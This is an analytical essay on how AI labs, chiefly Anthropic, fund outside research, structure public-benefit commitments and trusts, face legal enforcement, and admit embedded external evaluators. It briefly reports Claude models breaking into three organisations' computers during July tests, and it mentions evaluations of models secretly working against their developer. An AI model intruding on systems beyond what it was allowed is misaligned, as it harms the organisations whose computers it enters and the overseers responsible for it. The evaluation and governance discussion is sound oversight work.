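Critics of the labs argue that frightening news about AI can be good advertising. Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of office work, which an employer might take as a reason to buy Claude. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it. If these critics are right, a lab that publishes an alarming result may be giving up less than it seems.

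Most findings could help a lab in one way and hurt it in another.

| Finding | How it could help the lab | How it could hurt the lab |
|---|---|---|
| AI may replace many office workers | Suggests that the product is powerful | Public anger, new taxes or stricter rules |
| Claude broke into three organisations | Suggests some skill at hacking | Shows poor control of tests; possible legal claims |
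| Junior engineers understood their work less | Little, beyond a reputation for candour | Employers may limit use of the product |
| Heavy chatbot use goes with loneliness | Little, beyond a reputation for candour | Lawsuits or limits on use by children |

The objection is strongest for broad predictions about AI as a whole, which do a lab little harm because any hostility falls on its rivals too. It is much weaker for a specific fault in the lab's own product. The July incidents were also poor advertising, since the models got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the main lesson was that Anthropic didn't know its test machines were online.

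Saunders thinks Anthropic's brand rests partly on publishing unflattering results. That doesn't make the results false, and it gives the company a reason to keep publishing them. But this incentive is probably weaker for a finding that would cost billions in sales than for a small embarrassment. A few candid papers about regretful users don't show whether the company would publish a finding that damaging.

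A founder could make "unfavourable" easier to define by asking researchers to write down, before each study starts, which results would be bad for the company and why. For example, a result might reduce sales, give a regulator grounds to act, or strengthen a plaintiff's case. After a few years, an outsider could count how many of the listed results the company had published, whereas without a list the company can describe almost any publication as brave.

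### How far the medical evidence carries over

Most medical trials list their funders, and many test similar treatments in similar ways, so reviewers can sort them by sponsor and compare the results. Nobody can yet do the same for AI. On many questions, only the company has the usage records or the unreleased model, so there are no independent studies to compare with its own. A favourable result is also easier to define for a drug, which either helped patients or didn't. The Cochrane review's figure of 1.34 therefore doesn't justify discounting every lab's findings by a quarter.

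The effect could be larger in AI than in medicine, because regulators make drug companies test their products before selling them, while an AI lab can often choose not to study a question at all. But it could be smaller, or reversed on some subjects, because the founders of several labs say publicly that their technology is dangerous, which drug companies seldom say about their products.

The ways sponsors influence medical research apply to AI companies better than the numbers do. TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for openness in medical research, notes that Lundh and his colleagues included framing questions and reporting selectively among those ways. An AI company can do both at least as easily. Medicine's experience with remedies is also useful. Saunders writes that drug companies left failed trials unpublished for decades, until reforms after the scandal over the painkiller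 Vioxx forced them to disclose more, and that compliance is still patchy.

An AI lab could start by publishing a register of its studies on social effects, including abandoned ones, with each study's title, start date and outcome. This would usually reveal no trade secrets. If OpenAI had kept such a register, readers could have checked whether the five sidelined studies ever began, without relying on anonymous sources.

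## Paying outside researchers without directing them

A lab can also pay people outside the company to study the effects of its products. Outside researchers keep their university posts, so disagreeing with the sponsor is less risky for them than for its employees. But the funding effect appears in medicine even though independent hospitals run many sponsored drug trials.

Suppose a university wants $10 million to test wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Someone has to decide that wage insurance is worth studying, choose this university over other applicants, settle the design, supply any company data, release each payment and clear the paper for publication. A sponsor that controls all of these steps is using the researchers as contractors. If it sets only the subject and the total budget, the researchers can be fairly independent even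 though it funds them.

### The Economic Futures Research Fund

Anthropic's main programme of this kind is the Economic Futures Research Fund, worth $200 million. Few details were available when the company first announced the money in June 2026, according to Newsday. They followed on July 22 in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The fund supports experiments and pilot programmes that could prepare society for AI's economic effects, in five priority areas:

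- how firms bring AI into the workplace, including trials that compare systems designed with workers against systems imposed from above
- help for people changing jobs, such as a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands selected retraining programmes to see how well they work in a crisis
- income support for people who lose work to AI, including long trials of unconditional payments large enough to live on
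- ways to give workers a stake in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives, and taxes that could pay for them
- public investment, such as guaranteed jobs or paid posts in schools, libraries and parks

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million. The fund could pay for 40 projects at $5 million each, but fewer than seven at $30 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments may apply. Individuals may lead a project only through their institution.

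Anthropic says it learned from an earlier grant programme that it struggles to manage many small grants at once. That is a fair reason to prefer large grants, but they go to few organisations, and a research centre that depends on one $20 million grant will be reluctant to offend the donor. Anthropic is also willing to work with partners that could run a series of small pilots. If such a partner chose the pilots itself, Anthropic would have less influence over who received the money.

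Anthropic chose the five areas, and its agenda doesn't mention an outside panel to select the projects. Many of the ideas come from the company's own Economic Policy Framework, published in June, so the funded research will partly test Anthropic's proposals. Some results could be awkward for the company. For instance, researchers may compare taxes on computing power and automation, which an AI company would have good reason to dislike.

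All five areas concern how workers, firms and governments could adapt to AI. None covers whether AI companies should release their systems more slowly to give people time to adjust, though the Anthropic Institute's agenda includes a similar question about the speed of adoption. Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its priorities, so a good application on this subject would be a useful test of how much its list of areas matters.

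The company wants grantees who will share what they are learning at key milestones, because a late answer may be useless to a government facing a wave of layoffs. But early results can mislead. People on a retraining course often earn less at first because they are studying instead of working, so a six-month report could make a good programme look like a failure. A researcher should agree in advance which results to release early and how to explain their limits.

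Sharing at milestones is also different from the right to publish over the sponsor's objections. Anthropic does not address that right in the agenda, so an applicant would need to check the grant agreement for it, and for any right of the company to read or delay drafts.

### The Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger source of money. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Research is only one possible use of the money, which could go to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers whom AI has displaced.

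At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares, so 5% would be $75 billion. If $1.5 trillion were the baseline, a 50% rise would raise the company's value to $2.25 trillion. The fund's original 5% would then be worth $112.5 billion, and an extra 2% would add $45 billion, for a total of $157.5 billion.

These sums depend on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed when it announced the fund. The Tech Portal values the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only shares already outstanding, and 5% of that is $55 billion. If Anthropic used its $965 billion valuation from May as the baseline, its value would already have risen by more than half at the offer price, and the board could have raised the fund's stake to 7%, or $105 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* also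 lists the method of calculating the milestones and any ceiling on the stake as undisclosed.

The board does not have to add any shares as the company grows, so buyers of Anthropic's stock and charities hoping for a grant should treat the extra 2% as only a possibility.

A bigger uncertainty is who will control the fund. Anthropic will wholly own it as a limited liability company (LLC), and the sole owner of an LLC can normally appoint its managers and rewrite its operating agreement. Unless Anthropic gives up some of that power, its board can decide what the fund supports and when it pays. Anthropic also keeps control of any shares it moves into the fund, and the public benefits only once the fund gives away shares or cash.

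Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could switch between different forms of giving, but that choice also weakens outside scrutiny. The Associated Press reported that LLCs face fewer disclosure requirements than charitable foundations, and the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told the agency that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). An LLC also has no minimum payout, whereas an American private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. On $75 billion, that would be $3.75 billion a year, almost 19 times the whole Economic Futures Research Fund.

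The fund will need a way to get money from its shares. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, suggested future share sales or possibly dividends, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Either way, the fund's budget depends on Anthropic's success, so a manager choosing between two studies would know that one might lower the value of everything the fund owned.

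Two of the announced limits help. The fund will not vote its shares, so management can't use them to win a stockholder vote. Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that the fund will hold non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving anywhere. It should still clarify whether a think tank that receives a grant may lobby with the other money that the grant frees up.

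Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, but the fund accounts for only 5 percentage points of that. The rest comes from earlier commitments, including the co-founders' equity pledge and a scheme that matches employees' pledges. About half of employees take part in the scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Researchers seeking money from these sources may have to persuade private donors, whose priorities can differ from the company's.

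Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic promised more details in the coming months and a public-benefit report on its progress toward its mission. The most useful detail would be who can approve a grant against management's wishes. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told the Associated Press that he would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening.

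The OpenAI Foundation has gone further in setting a timetable. EconoTimes also reports that in March 2026 the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in disease research, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes. That is five times Anthropic's research fund, but it covers many subjects besides economics, and some of it will not pay for research. The Foundation is a separate nonprofit, so OpenAI can't simply take the money back. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so a grantee studying OpenAI's effect on jobs would still depend on people responsible for the company.

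### The terms that protect independence

A sponsor can give up control over which projects it funds by letting outsiders choose them. The best arrangement is to pay a body that already runs fair competitions, such as a national science agency, and let it appoint the reviewers. A panel that the sponsor appoints and can replace is less independent. Even with a good panel, the sponsor may have narrowed the questions before anyone applied, so the panel should be able to fund work on other questions.

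Researchers also need the right to publish without the sponsor's approval. As at an in-house institute, the sponsor should have only a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to point out errors or remove customers' data. Without a deadline, a sponsor can keep a paper under review until interest in it has faded.

A pre-registered plan is a public, dated statement of what researchers will measure and how they will analyse it, filed before they see the results. Suppose a trial of an AI tutor measures ten outcomes and only pupils' enthusiasm improves. If the plan named exam marks as the main outcome, the team can't present enthusiasm as the main result without readers being able to spot the switch. Pre-registration restrains the researchers as well as the sponsor, and it makes abandoned studies visible. It does little good if the plan is vague or if the sponsor dictated the outcomes in it.

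Direct access to data protects against errors as well as bias. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to outside researchers left out about half of its American users. An Italian academic discovered the problem by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published. The researchers were free to publish whatever they found, but for a time they were relying on incomplete data. Researchers who can query the original records, under rules that protect privacy, are more likely to notice such a gap.

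Many of Anthropic's grantees won't need much data from the company. A team testing wage insurance can use payroll and tax records, which Anthropic does not control, but a team studying how office workers use Claude might depend on Anthropic's logs for almost everything. The second team needs much stronger promises about data, even if the grants are the same size.

The sponsor should also commit several years of funding that it can't withdraw. If a university receives a $12 million grant in three equal yearly payments, the sponsor still holds $8 million when the first results arrive. Even without a threat, staff whose salaries depend on the next payment can see the risk of displeasing the sponsor. The sponsor can remove this pressure by paying the whole sum at the start into an account run by a third party, refundable only for fraud or a failure to do the work. Researchers might still soften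 a paper in the hope of a second grant, and no contract can entirely prevent that.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute shows how most of these terms can work together. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle manufacturers set it up in Boston in 1980 to study the health effects of pollution from vehicles. Each side usually provides about half of the institute's core budget. Manufacturers benefit from findings that pollution is less harmful than people thought, while a regulator may want findings that support its rules, so each has a reason to object if the institute favors the other.

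Neither sponsor runs the institute, which has an independent board. One committee of scientists develops the research programme, holds competitions and chooses the investigators. A different committee, which took no part in choosing them, reviews the finished work and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with the investigators' report. The institute publishes results whether or not its sponsors like them, and does not recommend policies. The separate review is particularly sensible, because people who picked a project have some interest in its success.

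The institute's best-known test came after a dispute over air pollution and early death. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery and colleagues, 1993) had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study using American Cancer Society data (Pope and colleagues, 1995) found a 17% difference between the areas with the most and the least fine-particle pollution.

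The EPA relied on both studies in 1997, when it set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard had run the six-city study and promised its participants confidentiality, so it asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis instead. The institute held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

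Krewski's team had access to the original data. It checked samples of the computer files against questionnaires and death certificates, reran the original calculations, and then tried other statistical methods and other possible explanations for the deaths. The team reported in 2000 that the data were generally of high quality and that it could reproduce the original results. The link between particles and deaths held up in most of the alternative analyses. But the team found that the risk was greater among less educated people, and that sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, was linked to deaths in the larger study.

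The second set of findings makes the first more credible, because a team that wanted only to defend the EPA would have had little reason to look for a rival pollutant, and one that wanted to please the manufacturers could have emphasized it much more. Since both sponsors had accepted the institute's procedures beforehand, neither could easily dismiss the findings as the other's propaganda.

The reanalysis did not end the political argument, since a government can reject a finding even when good design has made it reliable. In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule restricting its use of studies whose underlying data were not public, which could have excluded both of these. The agency finalized a version of the rule in January 2021, and a federal court struck it down the next month.

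An AI version could take half its money from a government and half from several labs, each paying in proportion to its revenue, so that no single company could end the programme by leaving. The reanalysis took about three years, though, and an AI model might no longer be on sale by the time a study that long was finished. An institute for AI would need a standing team with data agreements in place so that it could start work within weeks. The air-pollution institute also depends on its sponsors to renew their support, so a founder who copied it should add a reserve large enough to finish existing projects if either the government or the companies withdrew.

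### The 2020 election studies with Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, gave outside academics unusual freedom to publish when it worked with them to study the 2020 American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led 17 outside researchers. They took no payment from Meta, which covered the research costs. They pre-registered their plans and had the final say over the papers' content, though Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds.

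Meta's employees handled the raw data. This protected users' privacy, but the academics had to depend on the company's staff to tell them what data existed and to process it. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think the project should be a model for future work between companies and academics. He thought the researchers had been independent only because Meta allowed it.

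The first papers appeared in July 2023. In one, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's normal algorithmic feed with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran for about three months around the election. People with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but the change had no detectable effect on their political polarisation. Meta presented the early papers as evidence that its platforms alone did little to polarise people, and some of the academics thought this overstated their results.

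The next year, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that users' exposure to misinformation fell by at least 24% while the changes were in force. The algorithmic feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment. A reader comparing the two feeds could wrongly conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

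Guess and his colleagues stood by their findings and replied that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might produce different results. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, which measured what happened in those months. But Bagchi and his co-authors were right that the emergency changes affect what anyone can infer about ordinary times. The right to publish could not fix this. The academics also needed a full, dated record of changes to the feed, and ideally a promise from Meta to keep the feed stable or to run a comparison after the emergency measures ended.

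The same problem could easily arise in AI research, because a lab may replace its model several times during a two-year trial. If office workers become more productive in the ninth month, the cause might be practice, a new model or a change in the hidden instructions that steer the model. Researchers should be able to keep using one version throughout the study. If the lab can't offer that, it should at least record the date of every change.

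### A checklist for reading a grant agreement

- Who chose the question and the winning applicant, and can the sponsor replace those people?
- How many days may the sponsor hold a paper before publication? A right to "approve" it is a veto, and so is a review without a deadline.
- If the sponsor calls something confidential and the researchers disagree, who decides?
- Did the researchers file a public plan before they saw any results, and must they explain later changes to it?
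- Who extracts the data? Look for a right to inspect the original records and a dated log of changes to the product.
- When may the sponsor stop paying? A clause that allows termination "for convenience" lets it leave without giving a reason.
- Can other scientists check the data after the grant ends?
- What else do the researchers receive from the sponsor? Consulting fees, free computing time and early access to models can all create dependence, and the sponsor may be able to withdraw them even when the grant itself is secure.

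## Who outside the company can enforce its promises

A university can go to court if a sponsor breaks a grant agreement. The public has no agreement with Anthropic, so someone else has to enforce the company's promises to the public. Stockholders, regulators, state officials and outside evaluators can each help, but most of them can more easily make the company disclose something than change how it acts.

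### Stockholders and the duty to balance interests

Only stockholders can sue a PBC's board for failing to balance profit against the public interest. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. In a listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million of stock is enough.

A plaintiff now needs $2 million of Anthropic stock. Before the listing, stockholders did not have that alternative and needed 2% of the outstanding shares. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, that was about $19 billion of stock, which few holders apart from partners such as Google and Amazon could have had. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is $30 billion, or $22 billion if one counts only outstanding shares, as the statute does, and uses The Tech Portal's figure of $1.1 trillion for them.

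Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so about 20,600 of them would have been enough to sue. A hundred people with $20,000 of shares each could pool their holdings and do so.

The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) set the threshold only for derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf, but the current text covers every kind of action. In a derivative suit, the plaintiffs must normally also have owned stock when the board made the decision, so an activist who buys stock after reading about a reckless release normally can't bring a derivative suit over it.

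Winning is much harder than qualifying to sue, as the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* found. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court read section 365(b)'s exception for decisions beyond all sound judgment as a test for waste, which roughly means giving away the company's assets for nothing. (Simmerman also helped design Anthropic's trust.) The court left open the possibility of a stricter review for sales of control, called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but the law firm Reed Smith notes that it has not yet been defined. The court hinted that MPower's process would have passed that review.

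Suppose a pension fund sues because Anthropic's board approved a dangerous model. If the minutes show that the directors read the test results and asked sensible questions, the fund will almost certainly lose, however bad the decision looks afterwards. It would have a better case if nobody on the board had seen the results, or if a director had a private deal that depended on the release. A director's ownership of Anthropic stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest.

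Even a successful plaintiff might get no money from the directors. Delaware companies commonly protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest counts as neither, unless the charter provides otherwise. A founder who wants the duty to have more force could write the charter that way, but some good board candidates would then refuse to serve.

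The law also relies on people who may not want to use it. Most investors who sue will think the board did too much for the public, not too little. With so few rulings, both sides are guessing. The online marketplace Etsy gave legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

### The benefit statement

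A PBC must give its stockholders a public benefit statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting those objectives.

The board therefore chooses the standards and judges whether the company has met them. If it chose "number of safety papers published" as a standard, Anthropic could meet the objective in a year when its safeguards got worse. The board could also choose poor standards unintentionally. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" might not even ask the right questions about public benefit, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

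The law does not require a public benefit corporation to use an outside standard or get an outside certificate, though its charter or bylaws can. Some get a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices, but it would provide little evidence about whether a language model is safe.

Now that Anthropic is listed, a journalist can become a stockholder for about $100, so the statement's secrecy matters less. The 2% or $2 million threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so a stockholder with one share could apparently sue if the company never sent the statement, but not to demand a better one.

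### Why the people harmed cannot use these rules

Under section 365(b) of the public benefit corporation (PBC) rules, directors have no duty to the people their decisions affect. A nurse who loses her job to Claude, or a company whose computers Claude breaks into, therefore has no claim under those rules.

There is a fair argument for letting only investors enforce the board's duty, because Anthropic's decisions affect almost everyone and people's interests conflict. If patients could sue the board for delaying a model that speeds up drug research, and office workers could sue it for releasing the same model, the directors would face a lawsuit whatever they did. But the rule leaves these people unable to enforce a duty that the law imposes partly for their sake.

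Outsiders who own no stock can still sue under ordinary law. The company whose computers Claude entered could claim for the damage, as it could against any intruder. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. American courts usually require a plaintiff to have suffered an injury or to be about to suffer one, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened.

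### Who can take the trustees to court

The trustees hold their power for a purpose, so someone must be able to enforce that purpose if they ignore it. Stein-Perlman noticed that, according to Morley and colleagues, the company can do this, as can stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Delaware law lets a trust limit the right to sue to people it chooses.

The trust exists to restrain the company and its investors, but they are also the ones who may enforce it. If the trustees lazily approved whatever reached them, the company would save time and the investors would get their products sooner, so neither would have much reason to object. Both would have a reason to sue if the trustees became strict. They could argue that the trustees had neglected the commercial half of their purpose, which is to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission.

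Enforcement by the company is also circular, because Anthropic's board would normally decide whether to sue, and the trustees elect most of the board.

Defenders of the design have two reasonable answers, but both have limits. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, an enforcer has a fiduciary duty when using its power, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, so the company could not properly use that power just to raise profits. But someone would have to hold the enforcer to its duty, so the original problem remains. Some stockholders, including employees and perhaps a few pension funds, also care about the mission, but they may own too little stock to enforce the trust. If the agreement required even 0.1% of the equity, they would need about $1.1 billion of it. To judge the trust, a reader would need to know the actual percentage and holding period.

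An outsider's only option is to ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. Unless the trust's terms rule it out, a person may do this if their interest in the trust's purpose is more than "a general public interest". A hospital harmed by a Claude model might qualify, but someone who simply fears AI would not.

A founder could avoid most of these problems by naming an independent enforcer, such as a retired judge with a budget for lawyers. OpenAI's Foundation already answers to two attorneys general, who don't need to own shares to hold it to its promises.

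### What securities law adds

Anthropic's listing also made it subject to securities rules that are unrelated to public benefit. A company that sells shares through a prospectus is liable to buyers for materially false or misleading statements in it. Buyers can sue without owning $2 million of stock or proving that the company meant to deceive them. The SEC can also bring its own case.

In the prospectus, Anthropic said that the trust's arrangements give the trustees "sufficient independence" to ensure that the company strikes the right balance. If emails later showed that executives had been telling the trustees whom to elect, a buyer could argue that this statement was false.

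However, this remedy only compensates investors for lost money. Damages for a misleading prospectus depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the buyer paid, with that price capped at the offer price. Someone who bought at $83 could recover nothing while the shares traded at $97, even if Anthropic had hidden a serious danger to the public. Investors would also have no claim for being misled if the board openly gave the public's interest very little weight.

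Disclosure may be more useful than the lawsuits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as other parts of Anthropic's structure, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their confidence.

According to the prospectus, the trustees elect three of the seven directors by themselves. They also nominate a fourth, but that director can't join or leave the board without the consent of its nominating committee, which the Associated Press expects the founders to control. Zvi called this seat "trickier". Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. In the earlier example of a disputed release, the trustees could therefore replace three directors on their own but would need the founders' cooperation to replace a majority. Gadinis also concludes that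 the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point.

### Audits required by law and audits by agreement

No law requires an independent audit of whether a PBC pursues its mission. A state can instead require audits of a developer's safety practices, and Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. A company can't cancel a legally required audit after a bad report, as it could a voluntary one. The effect of such a law depends on who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor may demand, and the penalty for refusing. An auditor could also find that a company had followed all its safety procedures without learning whether they were any good.

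The White House accord that AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 is voluntary. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. A company can satisfy this provision by choosing an evaluator it likes and a question it expects to answer well. President Trump's praise for the executives' "tremendous self-policing" does not indicate that he plans to check whether they comply.

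A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable if a company advertises it and then breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has opened an investigation of the AI industry. States have similar powers. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI for allegedly concealing risks and using inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. Federal and state officials can demand documents and ask a court for penalties, so they are probably the public's strongest outside enforcers. But they enforce rules against deception and harm, so they can't order Anthropic's directors to put humanity first.

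### The evaluators now working inside the labs

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The aim is for outsiders to watch a model's development as well as test the finished product. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier.

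METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under the older, restrictive terms, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. By late November, both companies had made new arrangements.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Safety practices, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic pays for the work |
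| METR | Anthropic | Risks from models and how the company handles them | Access like an employee's; METR publishes its results |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

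Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, and OpenAI with Transluce.

METR's position at Anthropic looks the most independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

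Accenture is a more doubtful choice. It and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work while doing other significant business with the same lab. That rule is sensible, but it leaves the work to small nonprofits that have to find funding elsewhere.

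OpenAI's terms with Apollo are better than its June terms with METR, but they leave a gap in what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer said.

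Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He seems right, since OpenAI gives each team the access it thinks that team's evaluation needs, which is much narrower than an employee's. OpenAI's staff may also be cautious with visiting evaluators. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

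The teams are small as well. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, nearly 900 for each person on METR's team of six. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he preferred the arrangement to nothing. A team of that size can still test a few important claims thoroughly. Under the method Apollo proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states why it believes a model is safe, and the evaluators try to show whether each claim is true.

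None of these evaluators can make a company delay a model, though they can publish their findings, or leave and explain why. Their findings would have more influence if they went directly to people with voting power. For example, Anthropic could let METR send its reports to the trustees and the board's safety and risk committee (currently Narasimhan and Liddell) at the same time as to management.

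### Investors who carry the risk without a vote

Anthropic's public investors object that they can lose money because of decisions made by people they can't remove. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so they would win even if every Class A share voted against them. The company has warned investors that its structure may lead to decisions that lower the value of their stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors could value the shares at a discount because of the PBC form.

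The objection also concerns safety. The Straits Times cites Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety. Stockholder activists had raised the subject at its annual meetings for years, but the company resisted them. Investors can sometimes see a danger that a founder prefers to ignore, and a founder with a fixed voting majority can keep ignoring it.

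Anthropic replies that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that ordinary investors might push it to take risks with other people's safety. It told buyers about the arrangement before they bought, and they paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed.

That answer is good for a hedge fund, which could have bought something else, but weaker for members of a pension scheme that tracks a stock index and has to buy Anthropic when the index includes it. The company could help them without giving up control by publishing how Class A holders voted on each proposal, excluding the founders' shares. A large vote against management would be embarrassing even though it wouldn't change the outcome.

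### Trustees without a public mandate

Some critics, among them the Guardrails Alliance and unions, object on democratic grounds that trustees who choose one another have no public mandate. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who then picked the rest. People who might lose their jobs to Claude had no vote at either stage. In these critics' view, an economist or a general may know a great deal about what AI could do to people and still have no right to decide what risks the public should accept.

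The trust's defenders can reply that no company's directors have a public mandate either. Without the trust, stockholders would elect the whole board, and workers would have no more say than they do now. Hospitals and universities also have boards that choose their own successors, and few people call those boards illegitimate. The trust also doesn't stop a legislature from passing a law. Direct political control is risky too, because a president who could appoint Anthropic's trustees could use the company against opponents.

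The reply shows that the trust is better than ordinary governance, or at least no less democratic, but not that it can replace legislation. The critics' case would be strongest if Anthropic, or a politician friendly to it, cited the trust as a reason to leave the company unregulated.

### Officials who wanted the listing delayed

On October 15, 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Amodei to delay Anthropic's IPO. Amodei had called for slower development of frontier AI, and Levine argued that the same prudence should apply to the timing of the IPO. He wanted Anthropic to address its safety and governance problems first, "instead of proceeding headlong with its IPO", according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. The funds then had only about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, through private equity, but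 they track the Russell 3000 and would become long-term investors once the index included Anthropic.

Levine could only ask for what he wanted, and the SEC could not have granted it, because the SEC checks whether a company has disclosed the risks of an offering, not whether the offering is wise.

The shares began trading five weeks later. Amodei wrote that day that the listing strengthened Anthropic's finances and its resolve, and that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic did not urgently need the money and could have afforded the delay Levine requested. It already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, although its commitments for computing were several times larger. But a delay would also have hurt the public, because the listing made the trust agreement public and let stockholders qualify to sue by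 meeting the $2 million threshold. The city's funds will be able to sue if they come to own that much stock directly.

### Trustees chosen by lot

One answer to the complaint about mandates is to keep the purpose trust and let randomly selected citizens govern it. An organiser would invite people at random and choose from those who accept a group that resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members would be paid and would hear from experts who disagreed. They would vote the trust's share for a fixed term before a new group replaced them. Delaware's statute requires a purpose trust to have an attainable purpose, and it doesn't require the trustees to be experts.

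Citizens chosen this way would owe nothing to the company or to earlier trustees. They would also be less likely to share the assumptions of people who work in AI.

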